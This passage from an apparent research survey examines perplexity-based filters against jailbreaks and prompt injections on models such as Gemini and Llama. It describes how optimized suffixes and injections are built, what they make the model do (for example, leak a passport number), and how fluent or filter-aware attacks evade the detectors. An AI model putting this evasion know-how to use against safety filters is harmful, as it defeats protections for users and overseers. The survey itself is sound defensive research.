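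The post then simulated the band from averaging alone. It used requests of about 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10 and suffixes of about 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000, each with some random variation. Under the formula above, a 10-token request with such a suffix has a perplexity of about 3,200, and a 20-token request about 960. The simulated points landed almost exactly on the real ones, though the comparison was only by eye. The simulation also assumes that the request barely affects the probabilities of the suffix tokens, which the post calls a big assumption. Still, it shows that averaging can explain the slope without any special property of attacks.

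Alon and Kamfonas's classifier probably works partly because of this band. It could learn where short requests with suffixes of a standard length fall on the plot, but that region moves when the surrounding text gets longer. The LessWrong post also included GCG prompts of up to almost 2,000 tokens. As the length approached 1,000 tokens, prompts with a suffix became increasingly hard to tell from those without one.

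### Windowed perplexity

Windowed perplexity avoids most of this dilution. In the last row of the table above, a 20-token window that covers the suffix has a perplexity of 30,000, no matter how much ordinary text surrounds it.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a plain filter and a windowed filter on five open models of about 7 billion parameters. The windowed filter used consecutive chunks of 10 tokens. This size suits a 20-token suffix because at least one chunk always lies entirely inside it.

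They set each threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, without suffixes. With these thresholds, the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on every model they report results for, and the plain filter let through at most 1%.

On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of benign prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. This may be partly because the thresholds came from AdvBench, whose short, conventional requests leave little room for more varied ones. The windowed filter also judges a prompt by its highest-scoring window, so a long benign prompt has many chances to contain one strange stretch. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject one benign query in ten, and suggested passing flagged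 prompts to other defences instead.

They also tested attackers who know about the filter and make the search reward low perplexity as well as the target answer. The two goals conflicted, and the attack's success rate fell quickly as the search gave more weight to low perplexity. At the largest weight before the attack became useless, nearly all suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. By then, the suffixes worked about as well as no suffix at all.

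Changing the length of the suffix helped the attacker somewhat. Across three lengths, 17% to 32% of suffixes passed the windowed filter, and the most effective length had a success rate of 52%. Filter passes and successful attacks were counted separately, so a suffix that passed did not necessarily work.

This is some of the best evidence that search leaves a trace, because the trace persisted even when the search objective rewarded removing it. But the evidence covers only one optimizer in 2023. Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of text optimizers, and warned that they might soon improve.

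In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers later tried both kinds of filter on attacks against its Gemini models. In these attacks, an attacker plants instructions in material the model retrieves, such as an email. The filter scored only the email, and the researchers set its threshold using benign emails.

One of the Gemini researchers' attacks, a beam search, produces unreadable tokens. On Gemini 1.5 Flash the plain filter detected 75% of these attacks without flagging any benign email, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro it detected 68% with a false positive rate of 1%. Filtering in windows of 20 tokens did better, detecting 81% with no false positives and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. These false positive rates are far lower than those Jain and colleagues found on general instructions, perhaps because emails resemble one another more.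 The Gemini researchers expected more false alarms on prompts with code, web addresses or mathematics.

The same document also reports a much worse result, in which beam-search attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 97.8% of the time with the perplexity filter in place. Dilution may partly explain this if the filter averaged over the whole email, because the sample beam-search attack on Gemini 2.0 is a readable paragraph with a single line of gibberish at the end.

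### Finding where the suffix begins

A fixed window has to be about the right size, and it can only say that some stretch looks odd. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, developed a method that labels each token as ordinary or adversarial, so that the suffix can have any length. (Sequential tests, which add up evidence as the text goes on, also avoid a fixed window.)

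The method compares two explanations of each token. Either the token is ordinary, with the probability that the scoring model gives it, or it is part of an optimized string, which Hu and colleagues treat as a uniform random draw from the P printable tokens. If cᵢ is 0 for an ordinary token and 1 for an adversarial one, and sᵢ is the token's surprisal, the method chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

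cost = Σ [(1 − cᵢ) · sᵢ + cᵢ · (log P + μ)] + λ · Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ|

Labeling a token ordinary adds a penalty equal to its surprisal. Labeling it adversarial adds a penalty of log P, the floor for random tokens, plus an adjustment μ that reflects how common attacks are thought to be. The last term adds λ each time the label changes from one token to the next, because adversarial suffixes are unbroken runs of tokens, while rare words in normal text tend to be isolated.

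For example, suppose the penalty is 10 nats for each token labelled adversarial and 20 for each change of label, while a token labelled ordinary is penalized by its surprisal. A rare surname with a surprisal of 17 nats appears in the middle of an ordinary sentence. Its penalty is 17 if labelled ordinary and 50 if labelled adversarial (10 plus two changes), so the method doesn't flag it. If a prompt ends with a 20-token suffix that averages 12 nats per token, the suffix's penalty is 240 as ordinary text and 220 as adversarial text (200 plus one change), so the method flags it. Without the penalty for changes, the method would flag the surname too.

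Finding the optimal labelling takes time proportional to the length of the text. A second version of the method uses the same components to calculate the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the text contains any adversarial tokens. Both versions ignore the surprisal of the first token, which is high only because nothing comes before it.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 texts without them. Both versions classified every text correctly with all eight scoring models. These ranged from the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor, to Llama 2 with 13 billion. The labels for individual tokens were also accurate. The F1 score with the smallest GPT-2 was 0.94 at the default settings and 0.98 after tuning. With Llama 2, it was more than 0.99.

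Hu and colleagues tuned λ and μ to maximize accuracy on tokens and mention no separate test set, so the tuned scores may be optimistic. Tuning can't explain the perfect classification of whole texts, though, because the default settings also achieved it. The benign set is a more serious problem. It consisted only of plain-English requests from the same source as the attacks, with none of the code, fragments or foreign words that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. Even for requests of this kind, zero false positives in 107 texts is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3%.

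### Surprisal compared with what the model expected

High surprisal has an innocent explanation when the model had little idea what was coming, as at the start of a new sentence. Subtracting entropy from surprisal corrects for this:

excess surprisal = surprisal of the token − entropy at its position

A token with 9 bits of surprisal has an excess of zero if its expected surprisal under the model was 9 bits, but an excess of 8 bits if it was only 1. In information theory, a sequence is typical of a source when its mean surprisal is close to the source's entropy. If human writing is roughly typical of a good language model, its tokens should on average have about the expected surprisal, and subtracting that expected value should remove most of the peaks at sentence boundaries.

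Random tokens, by contrast, have an expected surprisal of at least log V, so their expected excess is at least log V minus the entropy. This difference is never negative, because entropy can't exceed log V, and it is large when the model still makes confident predictions. If a run of gibberish left the model completely uncertain, entropy would rise to log V and the excess would vanish, even though surprisal would still be about 15 bits.

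*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* tried this on GCG prompts with a score called S₂ (short for "surprise-surprise"), which is the excess divided by log V. A token exactly as surprising as expected scores 0. In an attack prompt that the post plots token by token, surprisal and entropy rise and fall together in the request, but in the suffix surprisal jumps while entropy stays low.

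The post also compares the two parts of the prompts across its sample. These are approximate values from its box plots, as fractions of log V:

| Measure | Request | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Surprisal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| S₂ | −0.2 | 0.5 |

For GPT-2, log V is about 15.6 bits, so a typical suffix token's surprisal was nearly 8 bits above the model's entropy, while a typical request token's was about 3 bits below it. Most tokens in ordinary text fall below the entropy, because it is an average that a few very surprising tokens pull up, so the second figure doesn't necessarily mean that requests are unusually predictable.

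Most of the separation in S₂ comes from surprisal, since entropy was about the same in both parts. Subtracting entropy widened the gap from about 0.5 to 0.7 and left little overlap between the two distributions. The correction might help more on benign text with many unpredictable passages, but the post includes no test of this.

The test was a small project for an introductory course on AI safety, and it used only GPT-2. The post doesn't give the number of prompts behind the box plots, or a detection rate or false positive rate for S₂. The test compared requests with suffixes within attack prompts, so it doesn't show how often harmless text, such as a list of product codes, would score as high as a suffix.

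## The case that the trace is clumsiness, not optimization

Nearly all the optimized strings in the previous section came from searches that change individual tokens and give little or no reward for readable text. Their high surprisal may come from that search method rather than from optimization itself. On this view, optimized text can be as probable as ordinary prose if the search starts from probable candidates. Fluent optimized inputs exist, and defenders have tested filters on them.

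If a language model writes the candidates, choosing among them can't produce a winner more surprising than the most surprising candidate.

### How far selection moves a text

The simplest case is best-of-N selection, in which software draws N texts from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers use it to improve models' answers, so researchers have studied how far it moves the output from what the model would normally write.

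Let u be the share of the model's texts that score lower than a given text. Ignoring ties, a single random text is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of N texts falls below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so after selection u has the density N·uᴺ⁻¹. This is also the factor by which selection changes a text's probability. The average of its logarithm over selected texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from plain sampling:

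KL = ∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

KL divergence measures how much evidence of selection an average selected text gives an observer who knows every probability exactly. It is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 12.8 nats for N = 1,000,000. Spread over 100 tokens, 5.9 nats is 0.06 nats per token, whereas the floor for random tokens is about 7 nats per token above text with a perplexity of 30.

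*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers give it as the exact value. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the software draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is usually true for long passages.

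### When selection shows up in surprisal

Selection could raise surprisal by more than 0.06 nats per token, because the bound limits the total evidence in a text, not the change in surprisal. That total, 5.9 nats, is a lot of evidence for an observer who can compute the selector's score. Such an observer could flag every text that scores in the top 0.7% of the model's output and would catch 99.9% of best-of-1,000 texts. A surprisal detector, however, can detect selection only if the score is related to surprisal.

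Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a limit on how far any measured quantity can move. If the quantity has a variance of σ² under plain sampling, and extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution (roughly what mathematicians call sub-Gaussian), then

change in the mean ≤ √(2 · σ² · KL)

The theorem also applies to a text's total surprisal, although it was written with rewards in mind. Suppose that the total surprisals of a model's 100-token texts have a standard deviation of 30 nats. With N = 1,000, the limit on the shift is 103 nats, or about 1 nat per token, which is 17 times the divergence per token. A shift of that size would nearly triple the perplexity.

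The actual shift depends on the correlation between score and surprisal. The table continues the example, assuming that the two follow a joint normal distribution:

| Correlation of score with surprisal | Rise in mean surprisal per token | AUROC of a surprisal detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 nats | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 nats | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.97 nats | 0.999 |

In the last row, the software selects directly for surprisal. The AUROC there agrees with another result by Beirami and colleagues, that the best of N samples outscores a random one at most N/(N + 1) of the time. With no correlation, the detector does no better than chance, even though the software has discarded 999 of every 1,000 texts. With a negative correlation, the selected texts would be less surprising than average, so a filter for high perplexity would do worse than chance.

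Both papers are about improving models' answers, and neither measures this correlation for attacks, where it could be positive or negative. Odd wording might make a model less likely to refuse, but clear wording makes an instruction easier to follow.

The formula also covers only one round of selection from a fixed model. A search that revises its candidates over several rounds can move further from the model's usual output. But a language model still writes each candidate, so there is no obvious reason for its surprisal to approach that of random tokens.

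### A filter tested on readable attacks

Google DeepMind's evaluation in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* included both kinds of search. In the tests of defences on Gemini 2.0, a user asks the model to summarize a calendar event. The attacker has written the event's text to try to make the model copy the user's passport number into the event's description. All the conversations and passport numbers were synthetic.

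Beam search, the attack from the previous section, adds unreadable tokens to a readable instruction. In the other two attacks, called Actor-Critic and TAP, a language model writes the planted text, which comes out as pushy but ordinary prose. The researchers set the filter's threshold to flag 1% of a held-out set of benign texts. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave up the number and the filter stayed silent:

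| Attack | Planted text | Success without filter | With filter, attacker unaware of it | With filter, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Readable | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor-Critic | Readable | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam search | Partly unreadable | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

The most direct evidence for the clumsiness view comes from earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, which used emails. They give a cleaner comparison because they measured how many planted texts the filter flagged. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged none of the TAP or Actor-Critic texts on either version of the model, but about 70% of those from beam search. All three attacks had the same task, faced the same filter, and scored candidates by their effect on the model. They differed mainly in how they produced the candidates.

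The Gemini researchers report two beam search results that seem contradictory but measure different things. In an appendix, they write that perplexity thresholding works "extremely well" against beam search, and report the share of planted texts that the filter flagged on Gemini 1.5. Their main results show the attack succeeding 97.8% of the time with the filter on, but that is the success rate of the single best text on Gemini 2.0, in a different task.

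One text that gets past the filter is enough to produce a high figure of the second kind. In the tests without defences, each attack generated fewer than 20 texts. If a filter had an independent 75% chance of catching each of 16 texts, it would catch all 16 only 1% of the time. The filter scores only the planted text, which is the same in every test conversation, so it presumably either always catches a given text or never does. The 97.8% therefore shows that at least one effective text got through, but not how many the filter caught.

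The share of texts flagged is the better measure of whether search leaves a trace. The best text's success rate matters more to someone defending a system, but it overstates how well an attacker who doesn't know about the filter would do, because the researchers picked the best text after seeing how each one did against the filter.

The fall in Actor-Critic's success from 96.8% to 65.4% is also hard to interpret. The filter may have caught some readable texts on Gemini 2.0, or the best texts in the two conditions may have differed in quality because they came from different points in the search, one after 16,740 queries to the model and the other after 58,240.

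Two of the three attacks did worse when the search took the filter into account. The Gemini researchers suspect that a defended system gives the search poorer guidance, even when texts that defeat it exist. An attacker can avoid this problem by ignoring the filter during the search, since TAP and beam search texts made that way still succeeded almost every time.

### An audit with no alarms

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit in which a perplexity filter missed all 346 successful jailbreaks, at first seems even stronger evidence. It covered six defences on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers wrote down the assumption each defence relies on and predicted what would happen if fluent jailbreaks violated it. They predicted that the perplexity filter would detect almost none of these jailbreaks at any threshold, and it detected none.

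The 3,000 records contain less information than the number suggests, because they come from 100 prompts, each run on six models at five thresholds. If the filter flagged 3% of prompts like these, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 100. The researchers also count 803 records as "filtered" by a heuristic based on token ratios, but don't explain how this is consistent with the detector never flagging anything.

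A more basic problem is that the audit studies semantic jailbreaks, which it defines as having perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so a perplexity filter could hardly have caught prompts that met the definition. The result confirms that the collected prompts met it and that such prompts still work on some models. With no defence, Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of the 100 prompts, and four other models complied with none.

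The prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and from the researchers themselves. None was optimized against the filter, so the audit provides little evidence about whether optimization leaves a trace. The same is true of the earlier failures on human-written jailbreaks.

Some of these prompts may count as optimized in a looser sense. People tend to share the jailbreaks that work, so public collections have probably been informally selected. If so, they fit the best-of-N analysis, in which selection need not affect surprisal. But nobody recorded the failed candidates, so we can't tell how strong the selection was.

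### What fluency costs an attacker

Someone who thinks that search does leave a trace can accept all this and still argue that a filter might make attacks weaker or harder to produce by forcing attackers to write readable text, even if it never catches a readable attack.

Requiring fluency excludes almost all strings. By the same counting argument as for random tokens, at most 30²⁰ of the 32,000²⁰ possible 20-token strings can have a perplexity of 30 or less, which is fewer than one in 10⁶⁰. The best of these can't be better than the best string overall. However, 30²⁰ is still about 3.5 × 10²⁹, and no real search finds the best string overall. How much effectiveness is lost by requiring fluency depends on how common effective strings are among the fluent ones and how well the search can find them.

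In experiments by Jain and colleagues (2023), GCG became useless once its objective gave enough weight to low perplexity, which suggested that lowering perplexity greatly weakens an attack. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, argue that this result created "a false sense of security". They measured perplexity with a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. Their filter scores windows of eight tokens and lets through 99.9% of benign prompts.

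The filter stopped most of the strings from ordinary token searches. When the researchers adapted the searches to the filter, GCG's average success rate across ten open models was 0.24, compared with 0.28 without the filter. The strongest attack they tested, another token search, averaged 0.82 with the filter and 0.89 without it. The drop varied between models. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

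This shows that it is easy to pass one particular filter, not that it is easy to write fluently. A bigram model scores only pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a nonsensical phrase can pass if each pair is common enough. The perplexity threshold of 38,276 was also very lenient. The bigram model used Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model that rated all of those tokens equally likely would give any text a perplexity of 32,000, which is low enough to pass. Jain and colleagues used whole language models with much stricter thresholds, and wrongly flagged far more benign prompts as a result. The two studies are thus compatible, since a strict filter may substantially hinder attackers while also getting in the way of ordinary users.

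The same comparison gives some evidence that making text truly fluent makes an attack less effective. Attacks designed to produce readable text did much worse than the strongest token search, even after that search had adapted to the filter. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, had an average success rate of 0.13, against 0.82 for the token search. However, the methods differ in more than readability, so the gap may have other causes.

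On Gemini, readable attacks were usually the better choice. The Gemini researchers ran each attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 in twelve scenarios with different private data, tools and formats. TAP's best text succeeded more often than beam search's in eleven of them. TAP also took fewer queries in all twelve, with a range of 1,080 to 4,860, compared with 12,519 to 250,375 for beam search. These counts exclude the cost of running the model that writes the candidates, but the researchers put the attacker's total cost for a highly successful text at less than $10.

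The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks differ. A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal that developers trained into the model. A planted instruction calls for an action that would be legitimate if the user had requested it, such as updating a calendar event, so clear and persuasive prose may be enough. There is little sign that fluency makes this kind of attack less effective.

Training can also change which attacks are worth using. Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, on examples of planted instructions, including some generated by beam search and TAP. In the calendar task, the success rate of new beam search attacks fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to 0% on the trained model, while TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time. In the email task, beam search fell from 74.8% to 4.2% and TAP from 99.8% to 53.6%. On a model like this, a perplexity filter would mostly catch attacks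 that the model already resists.

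## The case that human writers and languages share no baseline

A filter for optimized text needs a standard of comparison, usually a threshold set from samples of ordinary writing. The threshold will work on new text only if that text resembles the samples. But writers differ greatly in how surprising their text is to a language model and in where that surprisal rises and falls, and languages add further differences. On this view, human writing has no single baseline, and a detector that relies on one will misclassify unfamiliar writing as an attack.

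### Differences between kinds of writing

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) used a small version of Llama 3.2 to score several collections of Czech text. The scoring kept up to 512 tokens of each text and excluded the first 50 from the average because they have little context. The table gives each collection's mean surprisal per token and the standard deviation between texts. The last column uses these figures to estimate how many texts would exceed a threshold that flags 1% of thesis abstracts, assuming that the scores in each collection are normally distributed.

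| Czech text | Mean surprisal | Standard deviation | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 2.34 | 0.36 | 1% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.5% |
| Online news | 2.82 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Essays by native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 0.49 | 51% |
| Newspapers, magazines and books | 3.30 | 0.27 | 68% |
| Essays by non-native speakers | 3.48 | 0.57 | 70% |

By the same method, mean surprisal would separate the schoolchildren's essays from the thesis abstracts with an AUROC of about 0.92, although nobody optimized either against a language model. The AUROC for separating non-native from native essays is only 0.65, so genre matters more here than whether the writer is a native speaker. Part of the genre effect comes from the scoring model. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia and online news score low because Llama's training data included similar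 text.

These differences would have little effect on a filter for the crudest attacks. If the figures are in nats, which is usual for such software, a perplexity of 1,000 corresponds to 6.9, six standard deviations above the average non-native essay. The differences matter much more when the signal is weak. In the earlier example of a 20-token suffix after 420 ordinary tokens, the whole prompt had a perplexity of 41, or 3.7 nats, which is less than half a standard deviation above that average.

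Chat messages are often much shorter than these texts, so their average surprisals vary more. If the surprisals of single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard deviation of a text's mean is 3/√n, which is 0.15 nats for 400 tokens and 1 nat for nine. A threshold 2 nats above the average would then flag about 2% of nine-token messages and practically no long ones, even if the same person wrote them all. A short message also consists entirely of the kind of early tokens that Al Ali and colleagues left out. Both effects may help explain why single words and fragments of conversation scored so high in Alon and Kamfonas's data.

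Spelling errors raise surprisal too. Al Ali and colleagues examined non-native essays token by token and found that the first token of a correctly spelled word was often hard to predict, but the rest were easy. In misspelt words, the later tokens were also improbable. For instance, the tokens of a correct word might have surprisals of 9, 1 and 0.5, and those of a misspelt word 9, 7 and 8. Several misspelt words in a row would then produce an unbroken run of high surprisal. The token-labelling method of Hu and colleagues passes over rare words because they tend to be isolated, so it is more likely to flag a run of misspelt words.

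Some unevenness in information density is deliberate. Meister and colleagues point out that prose writers often place short, dense sentences among longer ones to avoid monotony, and they doubt that this makes a text harder to read.

### Second-language writers and detectors of AI text

The best-known evidence that perplexity can mislead about a group of writers comes from detectors of AI-written essays. Many of these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI because language models tend to write more predictable text than people do.

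*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

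Liang and colleagues suspected that plain vocabulary was responsible. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell to 11.8%. Simplifying the words in the American essays raised the rate from 5.2% to 56.7%. The experiment supports their explanation, but it also shows that the detectors were more likely to clear a TOEFL essay after an AI had rewritten part of it. Academic abstracts also differed in perplexity. Among 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference with a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release, abstracts from authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the rest (p = 0.035).

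The essay samples were small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as in native language. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to assert a bias, but that a bias was plausible for detectors that use perplexity.

When Al Ali and colleagues rescored the same English essays with Llama, the TOEFL essays again had lower mean surprisal than the American ones (2.50 against 2.99), so the difference in perplexity was not specific to GPT-2, the model most of the 2023 detectors relied on. Plagramme, a current commercial detector, still flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. But its scores had almost no correlation with mean surprisal, so something other than low surprisal must explain those errors.

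In Czech the difference in surprisal is reversed, with non-native essays averaging 3.48 and native ones 3.19. Al Ali and colleagues' explanation is that a limited vocabulary lowers surprisal while mistakes raise it, and Czech's complex word endings give learners more chances to make mistakes. Among more proficient writers the gap was smaller (2.97 against 2.85) and not statistically significant, with only 29 essays in each group. Plagramme flagged 2% of the main non-native group and 1% of the native one.

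Comparing different people always leaves other explanations open. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, instead compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers with versions of the same manuscripts that native-speaking editors had corrected. The manuscripts came from the editing company Wordvice, where one of the authors works. Thirteen detectors scored both versions. These are the shares that some of them wrongly flagged among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced many of them:

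| Detector | What it uses | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average token probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Language-model probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Probabilities from two models compared | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | A classifier trained on labelled text | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag the text and MAGE less likely to, which is hard to explain if both detectors measure only whether an AI wrote it. Log-likelihood's false positive rate was almost 100%, probably because its makers set the threshold for text less predictable than academic prose. Binoculars' success is weak evidence that it works, because people wrote all the early manuscripts and a detector that never flagged anything would have done just as well.

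None of these error rates carries over directly to a filter for attacks, because such a filter flags high surprisal, which plain vocabulary makes less likely. A rough estimate from Al Ali and colleagues' figures, again assuming normal distributions, suggests that such a filter could flag second-language writers less often than native speakers in English but several times more often in Czech. A threshold that flagged 1% of the American essays would flag fewer than one in 10,000 of the TOEFL essays. One that flagged 1% of the Czech schoolchildren's essays would flag about 7% of the non-native ones.

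### Differences between languages

Support for UID as a general human tendency is broadest in speech, where people can slow down for less predictable sounds. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *A surprisal–duration trade-off across and within the world's languages*, tested this on Bible readings in 600 languages, averaging about 20 hours of speech each. They controlled for each sound's identity and position in the word, since some sounds take longer to say and the beginnings of words are both longer and less predictable. More surprising sounds lasted significantly longer in 319 languages, and no language showed the opposite. Speakers also produced sounds faster in languages with more predictable sounds.

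A written message doesn't record this timing. Two languages could convey information at the same rate per second and still differ greatly in surprisal per written word.

Word order also affects how evenly a sentence spreads its information. *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (Clark, Meister and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented language that has four equally likely sentences, "aw", "ax", "by" and "bz". The first letter narrows four possibilities to two, and the second narrows two to one, so each carries 1 bit. If every sentence is reversed, the total is still 2 bits, but the first letter carries both because it identifies the whole sentence.

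Clark and colleagues made the same comparison with Wikipedia text in ten languages, training a separate model for each language and word order. Real sentences had lower surprisal variance than reversed ones in eight languages, even though average surprisal was nearly the same. The exceptions were Turkish and Hindi, which normally put the verb after the object. Persian also has this order, but its results were inconsistent. They also constructed efficient artificial word orders for each language, and surprisal was usually more even when the verb came before the object. Someone writing in Turkish may therefore try as hard to keep surprisal even as someone writing in English and still produce less even text.

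The way surprisal changes through a typical sentence also varies between languages. Klafka and Yurovsky (2021), in *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages*, measured this using Wikipedia articles in 234 languages. They rescaled each sentence's curve to five points so that they could average sentences of different lengths. With a model that ignored context, surprisal generally rose through the sentence in English, Spanish and German, but fell in Hindi and Chinese.

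Giving the model the previous two words as context raised the curves' average variance across languages from 0.077 to 0.163. Languages with similar grammar and sound systems tended to have similar curves, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.20). Two words is very little context by current standards, so a modern model might give flatter curves. The study is better evidence that the shape of the curve differs between languages than of the curves a detector would measure today.

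Larger jumps at sentence boundaries would be a particular problem for change-point detection. In the illustrated stories in *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?*, the average jump from the last word of one sentence to the first word of the next was 13.4 in English, 18.4 in German and 33.8 in Bengali when the model was given neither the picture nor the earlier text. When it was given both, the jumps shrank to 3.7, 4.0 and 7.0, but the Bengali jump was still nearly twice the English one.

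Differences of this kind could come from the languages themselves or from models being better trained on some languages than others. Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, avoided the second possibility by using a compression program that starts without training on any language. The program predicts each word or character from the text it has already processed, and better predictions make the compressed file smaller. They ran it on 41 multilingual collections, many of them translations of the same texts, covering 2,069 languages, and estimated how many bits each symbol would need if the program had unlimited text to learn from.

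For United Nations documents in six languages, the estimates ranged from 4.27 to 6.25 bits per word, equivalent to perplexities of 19 and 76. That is a fourfold difference between versions of the same material. Languages that were hard to predict in one collection also tended to be hard to predict in others, with a median rank correlation of 0.74, which is good evidence that part of the difference between languages is real.

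### What tokenizers and training data add

A detector's measurements mix these real differences with two artefacts. The first comes from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary is built from a sample of text. Words common in the sample usually become single tokens, while words in a rare language or script break into short pieces, sometimes into individual bytes.

Suppose a sentence has a total surprisal of 60 bits. If the tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens, the mean surprisal is 6 bits per token and the perplexity is 64. If the tokenizer splits it into 30 tokens and the model gives the whole sentence the same probability, the mean is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. Splitting the same text into more tokens makes it look more predictable per token, so a filter for high perplexity would be less likely to flag it.

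Splitting words into several tokens also changes how evenly surprisal is spread. *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the beginnings of words are more surprising than their ends across many languages. If each of the ten words in the example carries 6 bits, its three pieces might have surprisals of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. The profile, which was flat with one token per word, now has a variance of 4.5 and a peak at every third token. A ten-token window now covers about three words instead of the whole sentence.

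The second artefact is that surprisal is higher for languages that were scarce in the scoring model's training data. Klafka and Yurovsky trained a separate model on each language's Wikipedia and found that surprisal was so closely related to the amount of text available that they had to subtract each language's average before comparing curves.

A weak model can distort evenness in either direction, as Clark and colleagues show with a simple argument. Suppose that a poor model's predictions are a blend of the true probabilities and a uniform guess over the vocabulary:

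model's probability = λ · true probability + (1 − λ) / V

With λ = 0.5 and a vocabulary of 32,768, a token with a true surprisal of 1 bit scores 2 bits, while one with a true surprisal of 20 bits scores about 16. The blend brings the extremes closer together, so the text looks more even than it is. But if a language were perfectly even, blending in any non-uniform predictions would make it look uneven.

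Splitting words lowers surprisal per token and poor knowledge of the language raises it, so the two artefacts can partly cancel in the average. An ordinary-looking perplexity in a rare language therefore doesn't guarantee that the scoring model understands the text or that the surprisal profile is meaningful.

### Messages that switch language

People often mix languages in a single message because they are asking for a translation, quoting a document or bilingual. Switching languages really does change the sequence, so a change-point detector can correctly detect the change but misclassify it as a sign of optimized text.

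Suppose that 20 tokens of English average 3 nats and a 20-token quotation in another language averages 6, with a standard deviation of 3 nats across the tokens in each part. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/20), or about 0.95 nats, so the two averages are more than three standard errors apart. If the tokens were independent and the position of the switch were known in advance, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than two in a thousand messages.

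Surprisal after a switch to another language depends on how well the model predicts that language. The first foreign token is often surprising because nothing in the preceding English signaled the switch. If the model predicts the language well, surprisal soon falls, since each foreign token makes others more likely, and the switch appears as a short spike. If it predicts the language poorly, surprisal stays high until the passage ends, much as it does in an adversarial suffix. Innocent switches are therefore most likely to look like attacks in the languages the model predicts worst.

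A script that the tokenizer splits into small, predictable pieces can produce the opposite pattern. If the foreign passage averages 1.5 nats per token for this reason, surprisal falls at the switch and rises again when the writer returns to English. A detector that flags increases would then flag the English.

Some detectors should cope with this better because they do not compare one part of the text with another. The method of Hu and colleagues checks whether a passage is about as improbable as random tokens. With the penalties from the earlier example, a 20-token quotation at 6 nats per token would receive a total penalty of 120 if labelled ordinary and at least 220 if labelled adversarial, so the method would label it ordinary. It would also miss an optimized passage with the same average.

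### Better units, models and baselines

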